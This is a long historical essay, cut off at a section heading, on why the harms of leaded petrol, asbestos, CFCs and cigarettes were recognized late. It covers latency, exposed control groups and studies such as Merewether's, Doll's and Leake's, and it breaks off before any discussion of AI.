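# Why the harms of leaded fuel, asbestos, CFCs and tobacco were recognized late, and which of the same conditions hold for AI

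## Four products whose harm was accepted late

Leaded fuel, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and cigarettes all sold for decades before most independent experts agreed that they did serious harm. In each case someone competent had pointed out the harm earlier, but people kept using the product. Yandell Henderson, professor of applied physiology at Yale, predicted this for leaded fuel in the spring of 1925, about two years after it went on sale. He warned that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly every motorist would be burning the new fuel "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. The federal government issued its first rule to phase down lead in petrol in 1973.

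Some of the harms people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) would also build up slowly, and the older cases can help show whether anyone would notice in time. They can do so only if we understand what went wrong in each, because experts and governments were late with the four products in different ways.

Henderson may well have made his forecast a month before the conference that the US Surgeon General, the head of the federal Public Health Service, held in Washington that May. Historians usually place it at the conference, as Needleman and Gee do in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, but it does not appear in his speeches in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), which quotes the forecast more fully, also cites the *New York Times* of 22 April. His speeches at the conference essentially gave the reasoning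 behind the forecast.

Lead accumulates in the body. Henderson argued that many painters, printers and typesetters already carried about as much as their bodies could tolerate, and that a small extra dose from the street would make them ill. He estimated that dose at roughly half a milligram for a man who breathed city traffic fumes for ten hours. The toxicologist Kobert thought one milligram a day was almost certain to cause poisoning. Henderson also said that 999 out of a thousand ordinary doctors would fail to recognize mild poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, he had seen physicians miss mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

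If Henderson was right, the lack of reported cases meant very little. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to the company that sold the additive, argued at the same meeting that it did matter, because 27 months of sales should have brought some poisonings to light. He assumed that the illness would show within a couple of years and that existing records would include it. Needleman and Gee consider both assumptions weak, and the later history supports their view.

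### The products

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that fuel companies mixed into petrol. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a small amount stopped "knock", the premature ignition that rattles a high-compression engine, which allowed more powerful cars. The lead left the exhaust as fine dust. Lead damages the brain, especially in young children, whose intelligence and attention suffer at doses that cause no obvious symptoms. Researchers have also linked it to high blood pressure, heart disease and kidney disease in adults. When the US government acted against leaded petrol in 1973, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

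Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat and do not burn. Manufacturers wove it into cloth, packed it round boilers and pipes, and mixed it into cement and brake linings. People who breathe in the fibres can develop asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Around 2001 asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The report also cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. Those cancers were committed harm, meaning harm that past exposure will cause even if exposure stops today.

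CFCs are synthetic gases of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and Midgley invented these too. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam plastics because they are stable, and so don't burn or readily poison anyone. That stability also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet. Thinner ozone leads to more skin cancer and cataracts. The worst thinning, the Antarctic "ozone hole", opens every southern spring and in most years grows larger than the continent. Doctors could not have discovered this harm by monitoring the health of CFC workers.

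Cigarettes became a mass product in the 1880s, when machines replaced hand rolling. Smokers become dependent on the nicotine, and the smoke causes lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease. The World Health Organization attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco.

### Four intervals

"Recognized late" can refer to delay in any of four intervals, and different things cause delay in each.

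The interval from introduction to early warning ends with the first credible, recorded claim by a competent observer that the product causes a specific harm. James I of England warned in 1604 that smoking was dangerous to the lungs, but this does not count because he was not a physician, named no disease and wrote before machine-made cigarettes existed.

The interval from warning to recognition ends when most independent experts accept that the product causes the harm. They usually need a baseline, which is the level or rate that would exist without the product, and attribution, which means showing that this product and not something else caused an observed harm. For a disease with many causes, attribution tends to start from the relative risk, which is how many times as common the disease is among exposed people as among unexposed people. Researchers then have to rule out each plausible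 confounder, another factor linked to both exposure and harm that could explain the association. For instance, if smokers were also more likely to live in sooty cities, city air might account for their cancers. Knowing the mechanism, the chain of steps by which the product does its damage, makes the case easier to believe, though people have sometimes made good decisions without knowing it.

The interval from recognition to control ends when rules or market changes cut exposure substantially. Entrenchment often lengthens it, because users and producers come to depend on a product and find it hard to give up even after its harm is known. The interval from control to relief ends when the harm itself falls. Its length depends on latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm, and on how long the substance stays in bodies, soil or air.

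The dates below follow the United States for leaded fuel and cigarettes, Britain for asbestos, and the world for CFCs.

| Product | Introduction | Early warning | Recognition | Control | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded fuel | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s | 1973–76 | Blood lead falls from 1976; polluted soil remains |
| Asbestos | about 1850s | 1898 | 1930 (lung scarring); 1960s (cancers) | 1998–99 | Forecast cancers run into the 2030s |
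| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1985–88 | 1987 | 2060s over Antarctica (forecast) |
| Cigarettes | 1880s | 1912 | 1964 | 1970s onward, slowly | Lung cancer deaths in men fall from about 1990 |

Almost every one of these dates depends on which event is counted. General Motors researchers first ran an engine on tetraethyl lead on 9 December 1921, the day that The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) commemorates. Drivers could buy the fuel from 1 February 1923. Needleman and Gee count from 1925, which gives 50 to 70 years between warning and phase-out. The 1922 warning is an October letter in which William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Counting warnings about lead in general could move the start back to Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, who noticed its effect on the mind.

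Recognition is the step in lead's history that is hardest to date. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, argued in 1965 that the amount of lead commonly found in modern bodies was far above the natural level. The Surgeon General told a Senate committee in 1966 that children might be especially susceptible. In December 1977 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that lead could damage the brains of people with no acute symptoms. Over the same period, American health officials lowered the blood lead level they counted as elevated in children from 60 to 30 micrograms per decilitre, and they have lowered it further since. Because experts changed their minds gradually, dating recognition to the 1970s is a compromise.

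Asbestos and cigarettes each cause several diseases, so the delay has to be measured separately for each disease. British investigators had established by 1930 that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs, and the first dust rules followed in 1931. Exposure stayed heavy for decades afterwards, so treating those rules as the start of control would wrongly suggest almost no delay. Asbestos was accepted as a cause of cancer a generation later than as a cause of scarring. For cigarettes, the date of the first credible warning is uncertain. Isaac Adler, an American physician, suspected in 1912 that tobacco caused lung cancer, but his evidence was thin. A stricter standard of credibility might put the warning in 1950, when the first large comparisons of patients with and without lung cancer appeared in Britain and the United States. Using 1950 cuts the wait for recognition from about fifty years to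 fourteen. Control of smoking has no clear date, because American cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963 and took until about 2000 to halve.

The dates for CFCs are more certain. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, published the warning in 1974. Control could be dated from 1977, when the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, or from 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the phase-out.

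Even allowing for the uncertainty in these dates, the delays came at different stages. Leaded fuel drew a warning before the first gallon was sold, but the government did not control it until some 50 years later. Almost all of that delay fell between warning and recognition. The 1973 rule came a few years before the Environmental Protection Agency's own summary of the science. CFCs drew no warning for about 44 years. Governments agreed a treaty 13 years after the warning, before scientists had finished confirming what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The harm is slow to ease because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

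Action on asbestos was delayed at every stage, but asbestos stands out for the wait after its harm was recognized. Britain decided to ban the last type still in use 68 years after the evidence on lung scarring was accepted, and more than 30 years after the evidence on cancer was. Action on cigarettes was also slow after their harm was recognized. A remedy for one kind of delay may therefore do nothing for another. If officials had paid more attention to Clark and Henderson, they might have kept lead out of petrol. Paying more attention to warnings would not have helped with CFCs before 1974, because only chemists studying the upper atmosphere could have given one, and none of them had yet looked into the question. By the late 1960s, a lack of evidence was no longer what kept asbestos on sale.

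### The European Environment Agency's case histories

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with environmental information, has made the fullest attempt to compare such cases. For its 2001 volume, it asked specialists to answer the same four questions about each of 14 hazards, including asbestos and CFCs: when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities and others did or failed to do, what costs and benefits resulted, and what later decision-makers could learn. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol and secondhand smoke.

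Many of the chapter authors took part in the events they describe, as the agency pointed out to readers. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs and related gases, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Herbert Needleman, first author of the chapter on lead, had published the 1979 study that linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ, and the industry had attacked him personally for it. His co-author, David Gee, started the project at the agency. These authors know the documents and the science as few outsiders could. But they had also taken sides, so their chapters are probably a better guide to what happened than to how it looked at the time to a reasonable person who disagreed. Some details also need checking, since Needleman and Gee date the Washington conference to 24 May, but the official record gives 20 May.

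A larger worry is how the agency chose its cases. Nearly all of them are false negatives, hazards that governments regarded as harmless until the evidence changed. The editors of the 2001 volume also wanted false positives, cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to submit them, but found none of the submissions good enough. The 2013 volume examined about 80 candidates and concluded that real false alarms were few. That may be right, but the people who made that judgement were committed to early action. The volume also included mobile phones and brain tumours, where the harm is still disputed. Such cases can show how a sound warning goes unheeded, but not what share of warnings are sound, which an official who has just received one also needs to know.

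The agency's answer to that official is the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full proof is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, as scientists and policy-makers tried to deal with dying forests, and entered German law through the Clean Air Act of 1974. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on environment and development, extended it to the whole environment, on the condition that measures be cost-effective. The German version also required the costs of prevention to be in proportion to the likely benefits. The principle therefore lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify action without requiring a ban on everything suspected of harm, but it doesn't settle how far to lower it.

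Much of that argument concerns the burden of proof. Henderson wanted tetraethyl lead off the market until somebody had proved it harmless. Frank Howard, who spoke for its makers in 1925, asked whether the country should give up a sure way to save petrol because some animals had died in some experiments. Rosner and Markowitz write that most of the public health professionals present thought it unfair to ban the additive without definitive proof of danger. Howard's question was fair, but he left out the difference between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly banning the additive would cost money and could be reversed within a few years, while wrongly allowing it would do irreversible harm to people who had no say.

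In September 1854 the London physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to the Broad Street water pump and persuaded the local authorities to take off its handle. Most medical opinion rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease, and nobody knew the mechanism until Robert Koch announced the cholera bacterium thirty years later. But the risks were unusually lopsided, because if Snow had been wrong, some Londoners would only have walked further for their water. The European Environment Agency cites him as an early model of precaution. The link he found was also easier to show than the harms of the four products, because cholera strikes within hours or days of exposure. The dead had drunk from the pump that same week, and their families could say so. Asbestos came into use at about the same time, but the people it killed had often stopped working with it decades before they fell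 ill.

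## Disease that appears decades after exposure to asbestos

Asbestosis usually takes ten or more years of dusty work to develop. Lung cancer from asbestos tends to appear 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. To learn how dangerous asbestos was, investigators therefore had to find people who had started working with it long before, many of whom had changed jobs, retired or died. Investigators got better at finding them between 1898 and 1964, and later studies found harm that earlier ones had missed.

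### The only survivor of ten

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, wrote in 1898 that asbestos work was among four dusty trades she had watched that year because they plainly endangered health. Doctors had blamed the work for damage to some workers' lungs. The government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found it sharp and jagged, like glass. Officials ignored Deane's report and similar ones that women inspectors made in 1909 and 1910, although nobody refuted them, according to *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter for the European Environment Agency.

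Deane knew only of people who had fallen ill and seen a doctor who connected the illness with their job. She proposed the kinds of death statistics that might have shown how many others there were, but the 1906 inquiry did not follow up her proposal.

A year after her report, Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for 14 years, the first ten in the carding room, where machines combed out the fibre. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people working there when he started, and that the others had died at about thirty. He died in 1900. Murray described the case to a government committee on industrial diseases in 1906, adding that he had only the patient's word for the nine deaths.

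If the story was true, a doctor visiting that carding room in 1899 would have found mostly newer recruits, many of them still well. The nine workers who could have shown the danger were dead. The committee could have looked into their deaths, but it checked neither those nor the health of the remaining workers, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Murray may have influenced that decision, since he also said that employers by then took considerable trouble over the dust and that the disease was less likely than before.

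The Factory Department surveyed the asbestos industry in 1910–11 and found no sign of a serious hazard. The industry had only started to grow quickly around 1900, so few of its workers can have been exposed for more than ten years.

### Workers still at their machines

In 1928, a patient with badly scarred lungs but no tuberculosis finally prompted a proper inquiry. Tuberculosis had made an earlier case hard to interpret. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) investigated whether the 1928 case was rare. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Price, an engineering inspector, estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain breathed pure or nearly pure asbestos dust at work. Merewether examined 374 of them and excluded 11 whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have scarred their lungs. He found definite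 asbestosis in 95 of the remaining 363.

| Years employed | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66 per cent for the longest-serving group, but the counts in the original come to 81.

The result depended on whom Merewether examined, and he deliberately picked the workers with the longest service. Of the 775 people he and Price counted on the dusty processes in several factories, 483 had worked there for less than five years and only 17 for twenty or more. They calculated that just under one in eight of the whole workforce had asbestosis, so a company doctor who chose people at random would mostly have seen workers too new to show any disease.

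Even so, his sample was healthier than asbestos workers as a whole, because all but one of the people he examined were at work on the day. Workers who became short of breath tended to leave, and he heard of several former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints. He and Price also studied only processes that used nearly pure asbestos. This was a sensible way to be sure which dust was responsible, but it left out the men who insulated boilers, pipes and ships, often for contractors who worked outside any factory.

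Merewether and Price explained why the disease had escaped notice. Lungs have spare capacity, so scarring can be well advanced before a person feels breathless, and the early cough is easy to blame on something trivial. The scarring could develop fully in seven to nine years in heavy dust, but it could take 15, 20 or 25 years in lighter dust. A factory that had only partly reduced its dust could therefore look safe for years.

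They expected better dust control to cut the disease greatly within about a decade, after a temporary rise from "accumulated damage, partly a legacy of the war years". This was an early account of disease that past exposure would still cause, but it covered only scarring. Doctors began to report cancers among asbestos workers a few years later.

### Lung cancer and smoking

During the 1930s, doctors in the United States, Britain and Germany described lung cancer in people with asbestosis. Lung cancer was still uncommon, so a cluster of cases stood out. German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos caused the cancer and made it compensable in 1943. In Britain, three investigations by the asbestos company Turner Brothers found no lung cancer problem among its workers in Rochdale, but the company's doctor admitted that he knew no statistics.

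In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to look again. According to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, he followed up 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they were liable to breathe asbestos. At the death rates of men in general, 15.4 of them would have died, 0.8 from lung cancer. Instead 39 died, 11 from lung cancer. That is nearly 14 times the expected number of lung cancer deaths, though Gee and Greenberg put the risk at ten times. The exact figure is uncertain with so few deaths, but chance alone could not plausibly explain the gap. Doll published in 1955, against the wishes of the company's directors.

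Doll counted deaths, so he could include men whom a doctor visiting the factory would never have met. But his group excluded anyone who had left before working there for twenty years, including those who left because they were ill, and everyone who used asbestos elsewhere. He could show that long service in an old factory was dangerous, but he learned little about shorter or lighter exposure.

Smoking made the next studies harder to interpret. Cigarettes raised lung cancer rates in the whole population, so the extra cases from asbestos stood out less. Many asbestos workers also smoked, and the two risks multiply. Gee and Greenberg cite later research in which asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about 5-fold and smoking alone about 10-fold. Both together raised it more than 50-fold, compared with about 15-fold if the effects had added.

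On those figures, of every 50 lung cancers among smokers who worked with asbestos, about one would have happened anyway, asbestos alone would have caused four, and smoking alone would have caused nine. The other 36 needed both exposures, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause. Removing the asbestos would have prevented 40 of the 50 cancers, and removing the cigarettes would have prevented 45.

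Figures for North American insulation workers fit this pattern fairly well. Among smokers who started the work before age 25, lung cancer killed 211, about 6.5 times the roughly 33 deaths expected for smokers. Among non-smokers it killed five, nearly five times the roughly one expected. Asbestos multiplied the risk by a similar amount in both groups, but it caused many more extra deaths among smokers because their risk was already much higher. Five deaths are too few to estimate the non-smokers' ratio with any confidence.

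A lung tumour usually shows no sign of what caused it, so official counts of individual cases miss most of the harm. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates that asbestos causes over 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year, though it calls the estimate uncertain. Its *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) reports that the state compensated 85 cases in 2024.

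### Mesothelioma and the people outside the factories

Mesothelioma is so rare without asbestos that a handful of cases in one place is suspicious. In 1955 a doctor named Sleggs, working near the South African asbestos mines, noticed several cases and referred some to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. The two toured the mining districts and asked colleagues and relatives about the histories of those who had died. They found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two of 47 cases, and published their findings in 1960. Many of the victims had never worked in a mine, and some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough.

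Wagner's group started from the disease and worked back to the exposure, the opposite of what Merewether and Doll had done. This method suits a rare cancer with a long latency, because it can find cases no matter where the patients worked or when they left. But the investigators had no healthy group for comparison, and in a mining district many healthy people would also have remembered contact with asbestos. They also could not say what proportion of exposed people would fall ill, because they did not know how many had been exposed.

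Experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos causes mesothelioma, mainly because of two further studies. In London, Newhouse found 76 mesothelioma cases in hospital pathology records going back to 1917. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

In the United States, Irving Selikoff noticed that 15 of 17 patients from one asbestos plant had asbestos-related diseases. The company would not give him its records, so he used those of an insulation installers' trade union. He examined 392 men with 20 or more years of exposure, and 339 of them had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and some had mesothelioma. The excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years.

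Selikoff's choice of union records mattered because they could be used to follow a man from one contractor to another. In this trade, they covered people who cut and fitted asbestos products with little dust control. These workers were at greater risk than the factory workers who made the products, but his study left out carpenters, electricians and others who belonged to other trades. Julian Peto, a British epidemiologist who later worked on asbestos cancers, called the earlier concentration on factories a "stupid mistake". A study cited in the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) linked about 46 per cent of mesotheliomas among British men born in the 1940s to building work, and 17 per cent to carpentry alone.

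### The latency lacuna

Gee and Greenberg use the term "latency lacuna" for the gap in evidence that arises when working conditions change faster than a disease develops. Researchers can judge whether a workplace is safe only after enough people who have never worked in worse conditions have worked there for as long as the disease takes to appear. By then, employers have usually changed the conditions again.

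Doll studied men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. A man who started in 1932, just after Britain's first dust rules, would not have reached 20 years until 1952, so Doll could find very few men who had worked only in the cleaner air. His results therefore mostly reflected earlier factory conditions. By the time the men hired in the 1930s had worked long enough to be studied, dust levels had changed again.

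At a New York conference in October 1964, researchers reporting on workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory thought it possible that "the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated". Selikoff and the British Factory Department did not see disease falling, mainly because they also counted people who used asbestos outside the regulated areas. In 1906, Murray had reasoned in much the same way as the Rochdale researchers when he told the committee that employers had dealt with the dust.

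Less dust does mean less disease, so the reassurance that lower dust levels were safe had some basis. But nobody knew how much less disease there would be, and for mesothelioma the answer might not come for 40 years. New workers would be breathing the supposedly safe dust throughout that time.

Researchers can estimate future risk sooner by measuring exposure inside the body instead of waiting for the disease. Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2018), in *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain*, counted fibres of blue and brown asbestos in lung tissue from people born in different years. Men born in 1940–44 had an average of about 62 fibres per milligram, and men born in 1960–64 about 11. Mesothelioma deaths before the age of 50 fell at a similar pace, from 184 to 35 per million. For men born in the late 1980s the average was about 0.5, which suggests a much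 lower risk long before most mesotheliomas in that group could appear. The samples for the youngest groups were small, and the method relies on deaths among older people to show how much disease a given number of fibres tends to cause.

### Why a ten-year study finds nothing

Peto, working with Selikoff and others, used the insulation workers' union to find out how the risk of mesothelioma changes with time. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, drew on 17,800 union members whose deaths Selikoff's team had recorded from 1967 to 1979. They found that the yearly death rate rises with the time since first exposure according to

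rate = b × t^k

where t is the number of years since the person first breathed asbestos. The exponent k came out at 3.2, and the authors preferred to say "between 3 and 4". The constant b depends on the type of fibre and the amount of exposure. For insulation workers who had started between 1922 and 1946 it was 4.37 × 10⁻⁸.

The death rate from mesothelioma at a given time after first exposure depended very little on the person's age at that exposure. This fits the theory that a cell turns cancerous only after several separate changes. If asbestos brings on one of the first changes, the others may still take decades, which would explain why workers' risk kept rising after they left the trade. Starting young still raised a person's lifetime risk, because it left more years for the cancer to develop. At the insulators' level of exposure, a man who started at 20 had about a 15 per cent chance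 of dying of mesothelioma before 80, compared with less than 1 per cent for a man who started at 50.

The formula gives these figures for 1,000 insulation workers, leaving aside deaths from other causes:

| Years since first exposure | Mesothelioma deaths that year | Total deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 17 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 56 |

A researcher who followed 1,000 new insulators for ten years would expect 0.16 deaths and would have about an 85 per cent chance of seeing none. Over 40 years, the researcher would expect about 56 deaths among the same men. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one death in ten years, the researcher would need to follow about 18,000 men, eight times as many as the 2,200 people in Britain who Merewether and Price thought breathed nearly pure asbestos.

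The real situation was worse, because the formula overstates deaths in the first 15 years. Peto and colleagues found that an alternative formula, in which the risk starts from zero ten years after first exposure, fitted the early years better and the later ones equally well. Under that formula, a ten-year study could not find any mesothelioma, however many men it included. A short study also has little power to detect extra lung cancers, because researchers must distinguish them from cases that would have happened anyway.

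Cleaner air lowers b, but in the model it doesn't change the shape of the curve. Judging a workplace with half the risk would take just as long and require twice as many workers.

### How much of the harm has already appeared

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how misleading the visible harm can be while use of a product is growing. Suppose that use doubles every D years, that each tonne does the same amount of harm, and that the harm always appears exactly L years later. The cases that have appeared by today then come from everything used up to L years ago. When use doubles at a steady rate, the total amount ever used doubles at the same rate. So the total L years ago was smaller than today's total by L/D halvings, and the share of the harm already visible is

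share = 2^(−L/D)

If asbestos use doubles every 10 years and disease appears 40 years after exposure, use has doubled four times since the exposures that are causing disease today. Only one sixteenth, or about 6 per cent, of the disease that exposure to date will cause has therefore appeared. The other 94 per cent will appear later, even if all exposure stops now.

With the same doubling time, a disease that takes 15 years to appear would have reached about 35 per cent of its eventual toll, and one that takes 20 to 25 years between 18 and 25 per cent. Investigators established the dangers of asbestos in order of increasing delay, with scarring first, then lung cancer, then mesothelioma. A longer delay left less disease to find, though other things mattered as well.

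None of the assumptions holds exactly. Growth is never perfectly steady. Willoughby's *Weighing up our past mistakes in regulating asbestos* gives British imports of raw asbestos as 24,000 tonnes in 1930 and 187,000 in 1964. That is a doubling about every eleven and a half years, which makes the visible share 9 per cent instead of 6. Latency also varies from person to person, which raises the share a little, to about 8 per cent if half the cases took 30 years and half took 50. If later use is cleaner than earlier use, each new tonne does less harm, so more of the total has already appeared than the formula implies. However, the share recognized as asbestos disease is smaller than the visible share, because the formula also counts cases that doctors put down to something else. The formula no longer applies once growth stops. The visible share then climbs until all the harm has appeared, L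 years after the last exposure.

British records allow a rough check of this delay. Official figures in Hansard, the record of proceedings in Parliament, show that Britain imported between 150,000 and 200,000 tonnes of asbestos every year from 1964 to 1973. Ministers later said that imports peaked in 1973 at around 195,000 tonnes and had fallen to about 11,000 tonnes a year by the mid-1990s (Hansard, 1996). In the early 1970s, when imports were near their peak, the cancer mesothelioma killed roughly 250 people a year in Britain. From 2011 to 2020, long after imports had collapsed, it killed an average of 2,508 a year, about ten times as many.

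That is close to the 9 per cent from the formula, but some of the agreement is coincidence. Doctors probably missed more cases in the early 1970s than they do now, and imports of blue and brown asbestos, which are much more likely to cause mesothelioma than white, had ended by 1980. The Health and Safety Executive counted 2,146 deaths in 2024, lower than the average for the previous decade, and expects the number to keep falling through the 2030s. More than 70 per cent of those who die are now over 75.

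Forecasters overestimated the peak in mesothelioma deaths among British men. Peto, Decarli and colleagues (1999), in *The European mesothelioma epidemic*, used death records up to 1989 to predict deaths from cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, as a guide to mesothelioma. Their predictions were very accurate at first. They predicted 9,686 deaths among men aged 45 to 84 in seven countries in the early 1990s, and 9,672 occurred. But their forecast for British men in 2015–19 implied about 2,800 mesothelioma deaths a year, while the actual average for 2011–2020 was 2,091. They had expected men born around 1945–50 to be worst affected, but in Britain the worst-affected men were among those born in 1935–39, which suggests that exposure had started to fall sooner than the forecasters assumed. Men born around 1950 were only about 40 when the forecasters' data ended, too young for deaths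 from mesothelioma to show that their risk was lower.

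## Measuring lead when everyone was already exposed

Researchers studying asbestos could compare asbestos workers with people who had breathed very little of it, but those studying leaded petrol soon had no such comparison group, because exhaust reached everyone and most people already carried lead from paint, pipes, solder and food. Health officials could miss harm by using exposed people as the baseline, or by looking for severe poisoning, which a small daily dose seldom causes. They did both for about forty years.

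### Five deaths in a week

On a Thursday in October 1924, Ernest Oelgert, who worked with tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, began to hallucinate. By Saturday others had to restrain him and take him to a mental hospital, where he died the next day. Four more men from the plant died within the week, and another 35 had tremors, palsies or hallucinations. Rosner and Markowitz count 49 workers in the process, so more than 80 per cent of them died or fell seriously ill. At least six men had died at the two other plants that made or tested the additive. Workers at one of these, in Deepwater, New Jersey, called it "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects.

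People could link these deaths to tetraethyl lead without a control group because hardly anyone goes violently insane and dies within days, and these men had all worked with the same liquid. New York City, Philadelphia and several states soon banned the fuel.

The deaths were poor evidence of the risk to the public, though, because the workers had handled a concentrated liquid that passes through the skin and quickly reaches the brain. Motorists bought a blend diluted 1,000 to one, according to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, and their cars emitted lead dust. Yandell Henderson, the fuel's best-known critic, had at first thought the public would be exposed to the undiluted additive. The real worry was the slow, easily missed poisoning that he predicted in 1925.

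A doctor who treated 39 of the Bayway patients in New York found that some had no symptoms and a normal physical examination, yet were passing lead in their stools. He suspected that a considerable number of poisoned people had never come to a doctor's notice. But officials mostly expected harm to be obvious. When the US Public Health Service first considered testing the additive in 1922, the head of the division that would have run the experiments opposed them, partly because ordinary use should reveal any danger. In 1925 the president of the American Public Health Association said that the statistics of the large cities gave no grounds for a ban. Those statistics could have revealed another outbreak of severe poisoning like Bayway's, but they could not have shown that a million people felt slightly worse because of lead.

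### The study of 252 men

After the 1925 conference, the US Public Health Service conducted the official study, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). A committee of seven medical scientists and chemists oversaw it from June 1925 until they signed their report in January 1926. James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, examined 252 men, nearly all of them during about two weeks in autumn 1925 in Dayton and Cincinnati, where drivers had used the fuel longest.

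Leake's study was carefully designed for 1925. He compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who did not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who handled only ordinary petrol. He included the other 61 men, who worked in two factories with a known lead dust problem, to check that his tests would detect lead. He gave each man a random number, so the other doctors and the laboratory staff did not know who had used which fuel.

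The two useful tests measured the lead in the men's faeces and counted the red blood cells with speckling ("stippling"), which lead can cause. The two groups of drivers had practically identical results. The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had somewhat more lead than the other garage workers, and 15 per cent of them excreted it at the higher concentrations, compared with over 80 per cent of the factory workers. The committee found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel and concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting it, provided that states regulated it properly.

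Men in the control groups had lead in their bodies too. Twelve per cent of the drivers who used ordinary petrol had stippled cells. The committee could not tell whether that mattered, because it had no results from people who neither drove for a living nor worked in garages. More than 40 per cent of the drivers and garage workers reported an earlier job that had exposed them to lead, usually slightly. Leaded petrol never made up more than 5 per cent of sales in either city, so even the men who used it breathed street air that was mostly free of it. This had changed by the late 1930s, when most American petrol was leaded.

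All the subjects were adult men who were well enough to work. Leake's doctors asked about memory and drowsiness and measured wrist strength, but they did not test intelligence. Ordinary complaints were also hard to interpret. One man, who probably had the heaviest exposure in the study, filled 50 to 70 tanks a night in a garage with almost no ventilation. He had been drowsy for four months, his arm muscles had twitched for about a year, and he felt pins and needles. Either lead or the carbon monoxide in the garage could explain all of this. The report counted him only as a case of eye irritation, because a hose had splashed petrol in his face.

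The committee knew that two years could show little. It warned that longer exposure might lead to recognizable poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and that widespread use might create conditions very different from those in Ohio. It asked Congress for money to continue the work, but the Public Health Service never continued it. For the next forty years, the industry carried out or paid for nearly all research on the additive.

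### Robert Kehoe's controls

Most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati pathologist whom General Motors had called in after the deaths at its Dayton plant. He compared men at the plant who handled tetraethyl lead with men there who did not, and found lead in both groups. Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body, but his critics thought fumes had probably reached everyone in the building.

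To answer his critics, Kehoe looked for people who lived far from any factory. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes how he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and measured lead in the soil, water, food and dishes, and in the villagers' blood, urine and faeces. He found lead there too and took this as confirmation of his view. But the villagers cooked in and ate from glazed pots that contained lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in the dishes and dismissed it.

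Robert Kehoe argued that because everyone has lead in their body, its presence there is natural, and that the amount people usually have is therefore harmless. To support the first step, he needed people who had never been exposed to lead from human uses, and he had none. The second step would not follow even if the first were right, since sunlight is natural and causes skin cancer. He did show that petrol could not be the only source, because people in a village with little traffic had lead in their bodies too.

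The mistake about the control groups doesn't depend on Needleman's opinion of Kehoe, whose manner he clearly disliked. Kehoe himself evidently saw the problem with the Dayton workers, or he would not have gone to Mexico.

### How exposed controls shrink an effect

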